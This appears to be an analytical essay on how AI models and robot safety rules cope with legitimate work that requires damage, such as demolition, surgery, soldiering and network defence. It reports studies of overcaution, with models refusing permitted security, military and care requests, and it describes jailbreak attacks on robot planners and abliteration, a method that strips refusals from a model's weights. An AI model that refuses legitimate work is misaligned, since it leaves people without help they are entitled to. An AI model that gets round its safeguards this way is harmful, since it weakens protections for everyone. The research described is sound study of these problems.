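A general-purpose AI model has no particular job, so its developers can't write rules to fit one, as the makers of a demolition robot or a radar-hunting drone can. The same model might plan movements for a kitchen robot and a demolition robot, and answer questions from a nurse, a burglar and an artillery officer. Developers train such models to avoid helping with harm before they know what each customer will ask for. This training acts as a harm-avoidance rule for every task, so it gets in the way when a customer's work requires damage.

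*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) gives the example of an instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg of a table. The instruction may be right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure but is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table, so a model needs information about the robot's purpose to tell the two cases apart.

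### Rules for office robots

By 2024 Google DeepMind had put a version of Asimov's laws into a prompt, whereas a roboticist whom Singer quoted in 2009 saw no way to build them into a machine. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI models chose tasks for 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. One model described what a robot's camera saw, and a language model proposed tasks, then checked each one and either chose a way to carry it out or rejected it. The robots made about 77,000 attempts, a few thousand of them with a person steering the arm remotely.

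The language model worked from a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The first three are adapted from Asimov's. Ahn and colleagues dropped the "through inaction" clause, partly because their robots had little power to prevent harm. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the other way round. Further rules kept the robots away from living things, sharp objects, electrical devices and anything heavier than a book.

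Dropping the First Law's "through inaction" clause removes the conflict between its two halves, but the robot would then leave the patient untreated. The table applies the main rules to two machines that AutoRT's designers did not have in mind.

| AutoRT's rule | Surgical robot | Demolition robot |
|---|---|---|
| Do not injure a human being | Forbids the incision | Allows breaking the wall, if nobody gets hurt |
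| No tasks involving living things | Forbids the operation | Allows work in an empty building |
| No sharp objects | Forbids scalpels and scissors | Forbids a chisel |
| No electrical objects | Forbids powered instruments | Forbids removing old wiring |
| Lift nothing heavier than a book | Little effect | Forbids clearing the rubble |

The rules that stop the demolition robot are all low-level rules written for a weak, one-armed office robot. The demolition robot's maker could delete them and keep the top rule, which forbids injuring people. A surgical robot's maker would have to change the top rule as well.

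These bans made the office robots slightly less useful. In one test scene, the check rejected a proposal to cut paper with scissors. Across 64 scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which Ahn and colleagues judged 31 unsuitable. The check rejected 17 of the 31, along with 28 acceptable tasks. Ahn and colleagues preferred too many rejections to too few, which is sensible when a wrong rejection means only that a sponge doesn't get moved. The other 14 unsuitable tasks all went to human operators, who refused to do them.

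In a tougher test, Ahn and colleagues tried to provoke bad proposals by telling the model that its job was to disassemble an office. Their sample tasks mixed violence against people with work a real demolition crew might do, such as breaking a window. Only 13 of the model's 49 proposals were safe and feasible, and with the constitution, the check let through 15, including those 13. That is a good result for an office, but the test treated demolition as a way to make a robot misbehave. It can't show whether the model would have distinguished breaking a window from hurting people if somebody had really wanted the window out.

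### Constitutions written from examples

Sermanet and colleagues doubted that a short handwritten list could cover enough situations, so they had AI models write the rules. They began with ordinary pictures taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. One model suggested something that would make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it to the picture. The first model then described several possible settings for the new picture, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules that would prevent the bad ones.

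The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also includes questions based on American hospital injury reports and on dilemmas from science fiction. Its validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people judged 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. A model's score is how often its answers match the human judgments.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each test twice. In the second run, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly, to measure how much guidance came from the rules and how much from the model's own sense of what is acceptable.

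| Rules given to the model | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, came from a constitution of about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. In normal use, this constitution beat having no rules by only about four points, and a single short rule did slightly better than the constitution. Long constitutions mainly helped when the model's own judgement was bad.

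"Amended" means that an AI model invented a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, then rewrote the rule to handle it. In one example, a robot following the First Law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation, so the amendment tells it to minimise harm instead. This is close to how Clarke read Asimov's stories. But the amended Three Laws scored worse than the originals in both runs. "Minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgment than "do not injure", which would explain why the amended laws did so badly when the model's values were reversed. No part of the benchmark focuses on jobs that require damage, so the scores don't show whether the amendment helped with surgery.

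Many of the generated rules would stop a robot from doing a job that requires damage. One constitution has a rule against contact with obstacles, which would disable the demolition robot, and a rule against destroying plants, which would disable the weeding robot. Another has a rule against harming living things. In a live demonstration, this rule correctly stopped the model from approving a knife cut to a hand, but it also led the model to object to cutting an egg. The model objected to cutting a banana too, because it classified the banana as fragile.

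These rules came from pictures of homes and offices, and Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend a single constitution for every robot. They want people to review and edit the text for each workplace. A factory might require robots to freeze when a person comes near, while a hospital needs robots that work close to people. This approach is reasonable, but much depends on who edits the text.

### Thresholds and checks that depend on the surroundings

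A more precise way to edit a rule is to set a different limit for each thing the robot might damage. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, call an instruction unsafe if the plan for carrying it out includes any action *a* for which

harm(a, x) > τₓ

Here x is a person, an object or the robot itself, and the threshold τₓ is the most harm that x is allowed to suffer. A contractor could express the work order numerically by setting a very high threshold for the condemned wall and a very low one for the gas pipe.

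This works less well for surgery, because the patient is a single x. A threshold high enough to allow the incision would also allow an equally serious injury elsewhere on the body. The designer would have to give each organ its own threshold, or make the threshold depend on the task as well as on the thing harmed.

AGENTSAFE's own tests are the same whatever the robot's task. They take place in simulated homes, where an order to destroy all the furniture counts as hazardous, although a house-clearance firm might give that order routinely. Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models refused to plan about 63% of instructions to hurt people, 14% of instructions to damage the robot and 10% of instructions to damage the surroundings. They refused none of the harmless instructions. Training had apparently already given the models something like separate thresholds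 for refusal, with a much lower one for harm to people. This suits demolition better than a household, where a robot that will plan to set fire to the curtains is a serious danger.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RoboGuard. A designer writes a few general rules, and a language model turns them into specific constraints for the robot's current surroundings. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody physically and avoid hazardous areas. If the robot's map shows a person in a corridor, for example, the model may write a constraint against driving to that spot. A separate program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces it if it breaks one.

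Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. When attackers wrote requests meant to get round a robot's training, the robot carried out 92.3% of them without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every harmful plan. The second program can guarantee only that a plan meets the constraints, so the remaining failures happened when the language model missed a constraint. In some test scenes, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

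The language model that writes RoboGuard's constraints never sees the user's request. This is a large part of why users can't manipulate it, but it also means a contractor can't tell it that today's job is to knock down a wall. The designer's rules would have to permit the damage. RoboGuard allowed every safe task in the experiments, but those tasks were to find objects and inspect harmless areas, and none required legitimate destruction.

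### How often models refuse legitimate work

So far, far more people encounter the conflict between a task and safety rules when they ask a chatbot or software agent for help with work that sounds dangerous than when they use a robot.

The highest refusal rates are for military questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, then put them to 31 public models. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 54.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 45.1%. Some models also gave evasive answers, which FitzGerald and colleagues counted separately.

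The veterans chose questions that they expected models to consider unsafe, so these figures don't mean that models refuse most military requests. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general ones look useless to soldiers. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in *ARMOR 2025*, where 21 models answered 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and rarely refused. Their results probably understate the problem, because they had screened violent content out of the questions. A few models still refused questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". The true refusal rate for a soldier's ordinary working day must lie between the two results, but neither study shows where.

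*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave watered-down answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for securing a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software, but zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Defenders can hardly avoid these words, because they have to describe what the attackers are doing.

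There is less evidence from medicine, and none of it covers surgery. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for robots that look after patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than a tenth. An instruction to cut a patient sounds much more harmful than any of these, so models could refuse surgical instructions far more often.

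### What removing the refusals costs

An organisation whose legitimate work involves harm could try to remove a model's refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues did this to their company's own military model using *abliteration*, which compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which the two differ, and removes it from the model's weights. Before abliteration, the model still refused requests despite its training on military material, and answered only 3% of the veterans' questions.

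The table shows how the model's average score on other military tests changed as they removed more.

| Veterans' questions answered | Change in other military scores |
|---|---|
| 3.0% (original model) | – |
| 39.2% | −0.1% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% |
| 82.7% (strongest setting) | −34.2% |

Removing the first two-thirds of the refusals did much less damage to the model's performance than removing the rest. No setting got the model to answer every question, and the strongest settings damaged it so much that it answered fewer. At the setting where it answered 93.1% of the questions, its scores fell by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but by only 4% on a cybersecurity test. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that armies need models that never had this safety training, though they would keep safety behaviour that doesn't obstruct a mission.

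Removing refusals may also improve results less than expected, since making a model willing to look for a flaw in a program doesn't help much if it can't find one. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) compared the ordinary versions of a DeepSeek model and a GLM model with versions that other people had abliterated to remove refusals. They ran each pair on two sets of authorised security tasks. The abliterated versions' success rates differed from the ordinary versions' by −3.85, 0, +1.67 and +11.67 percentage points. Only the last difference was statistically clear, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed couldn't trace it to the ordinary model's refusals.

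A more basic objection is that abliteration weakens the rule for every user and purpose instead of making an exception for one task. A model that will now explain an explosive to an army engineer will also explain it to anyone else who gets a copy. This is like letting the demolition robot into the building with no rule about the gas pipe.

### Who may grant an exception

Somebody must have the authority to grant a narrower exception. The candidates are the company that trains the model, the business or agency that deploys it, and the person typing the request.

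Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, divides authority among Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude (called operators), and individual users. Anthropic sets a short list of firm limits that nobody else can lift, such as a ban on helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. Within Anthropic's limits, operators can switch some behaviour on or off. Claude should follow an operator's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, but the more harmful the instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Users normally get somewhat less latitude than operators. Most other cases depend on Claude's judgement.

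The firm limits all restrict what Claude itself does, so refusing satisfies all of them. Similarly, a robot under Arkin's governor can satisfy all its constraints by holding fire. Unlike the governor, the constitution also treats needless refusal as a real downside.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Like Anthropic's equivalent document, it combines firm boundaries set by the company with judgement inside them. But it starts from the principle that the model should serve what people value, and that their instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what they value. Anthropic's document includes more explanation of why the model should act in certain ways, and gives priority to not undermining human oversight when aims conflict.

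The two approaches would probably lead to the same result for the demolition robot. An operator could explain that the model controls a demolition machine and may break the listed walls, and neither company has an obvious reason to object. Cases are harder when the operator is a government and the harm is to people.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

That case arose in February 2026. The US Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic already supplied the department and accepted most military work, but it insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop these exclusions. The department then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts its use in defence contracts, and Anthropic sued in March.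 A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

The department's best argument is that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful use of its system. Elected officials, legislatures and courts already decide how a country uses force, and voters can remove some of them, while a software company has no such mandate. Commanders also have to plan around their equipment, and a system that might refuse in the middle of an operation could get people killed.

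Anthropic's best argument is that the maker knows how its product fails. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are not reliable enough. Manufacturers make the same kind of judgement whenever they define an intended use. Husqvarna, for example, excludes explosive areas from the permitted uses of its demolition robot without being accused of usurping the government's role. Anthropic also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. An agency can lawfully buy scattered data about people's movements and browsing, and a model can assemble it into a detailed picture of each person's life.

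The comparison with Husqvarna supports Anthropic's limit on weapons more than its limit on surveillance. The weapons limit rests on evidence about reliability that a maker has and a customer may lack, and it should lapse when that evidence improves. The surveillance limit rests on gaps in the law, which makes it a political judgement. A company may reasonably make that judgement about its own contracts, but a legislature is better placed to settle the matter for everyone. The department's argument is strongest against a supplier that could switch off a system soldiers already depend on, and weaker against one that states its limits before anyone signs a contract.

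### Following the law instead

One middle position is that a model should follow the law, rather than its maker's general aversion to harm or every order from its user. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously unlawful actions even when their principals order them. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them.

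A model that follows the law would face much less conflict between function and harm avoidance, because the law already contains exceptions for people whose work involves harm. For example, a surgeon may cut a patient who consents, and a soldier may attack a military objective. The model could help plan a strike on a military fuel depot but refuse to plan one on a civilian shelter. Public institutions, rather than a company or a commander, would set these exceptions.

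A law-following model would give the Defense Department most of what it wanted. A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful. A law-following model would assess legality itself, and its assessment might conflict with the lawyers' during an operation, which armies may not welcome.

It is uncertain whether a model's view would be any good. In the test by Johns and colleagues, the best models answered 95.4% of the questions on military rules correctly and the worst 81.1%. One sample question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can get it right from memory without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, which is the part Sharkey considered hard.

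Legality doesn't address Anthropic's concern about reliability either. A weapon that is lawful in principle may still misidentify its target one time in ten. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is therefore more useful as a minimum standard than as a complete set of rules. A maker would still need to say which lawful jobs its model can do safely.

### Checking who is asking

These arrangements all depend on the model or its operator knowing who wants the work done and why, but a stated purpose can be false. A burglar can claim to be a locksmith, and an attacker can claim to be testing a network for its owner.

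Models respond inconsistently to claims of authorisation. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that people who announce their good intentions are often lying. By contrast, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no refusals in 400 runs across four models that were told they were doing authorised security testing. The models in both studies had no way to check the claim.

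Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, accept that an AI agent can't reliably verify a person's authority from a conversation. They propose that the agent examine the target before deciding whether to help. Under their proposal, the agent would always help with obvious practice systems, always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, and judge everything else by context.

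Jones and colleagues wanted agents to look at a system, recognise what it was and then decline the task, but current models rarely do this. The researchers gave eight models harmless dummy pages under the names of real websites, and four refused all or nearly all of the tasks, some citing the name as evidence that the site was real. In realistic environments built on real sites, six of the eight refused 5% of tasks or fewer. Only 18 of 800 runs showed the behaviour the researchers wanted.

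The fixed list also repeats an old mistake by ignoring whether the person asking has permission. Hospitals are often hit by cyberattacks and need to test their own defences. A rule against ever testing healthcare systems would block a hospital's security team as well as criminals, even if the team had permission. The harm a mistake could do to these systems is a good reason to demand stronger proof of authority, but not to ignore that authority.

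Stronger proof has to come from outside the conversation. A security team could show that it controls a system by making a change that only an administrator can make, as website owners do to obtain a security certificate. A contractor could sign the work order with a cryptographic key, and ordinary software could check the signature and the robot's location before passing the list of walls to the model. An army could use a separate service open only to vetted users. In each case, someone else verifies the exception before the model receives it, and users cannot widen it through anything they type.

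A signature proves who gave permission, but not that the person was honest or entitled to give it. A contractor could sign for a wall that belongs to the neighbour, and an officer could describe an apartment block as a barracks. The software could also check the property register to see who owns the wall, but it may have no independent record to check the officer's description against.
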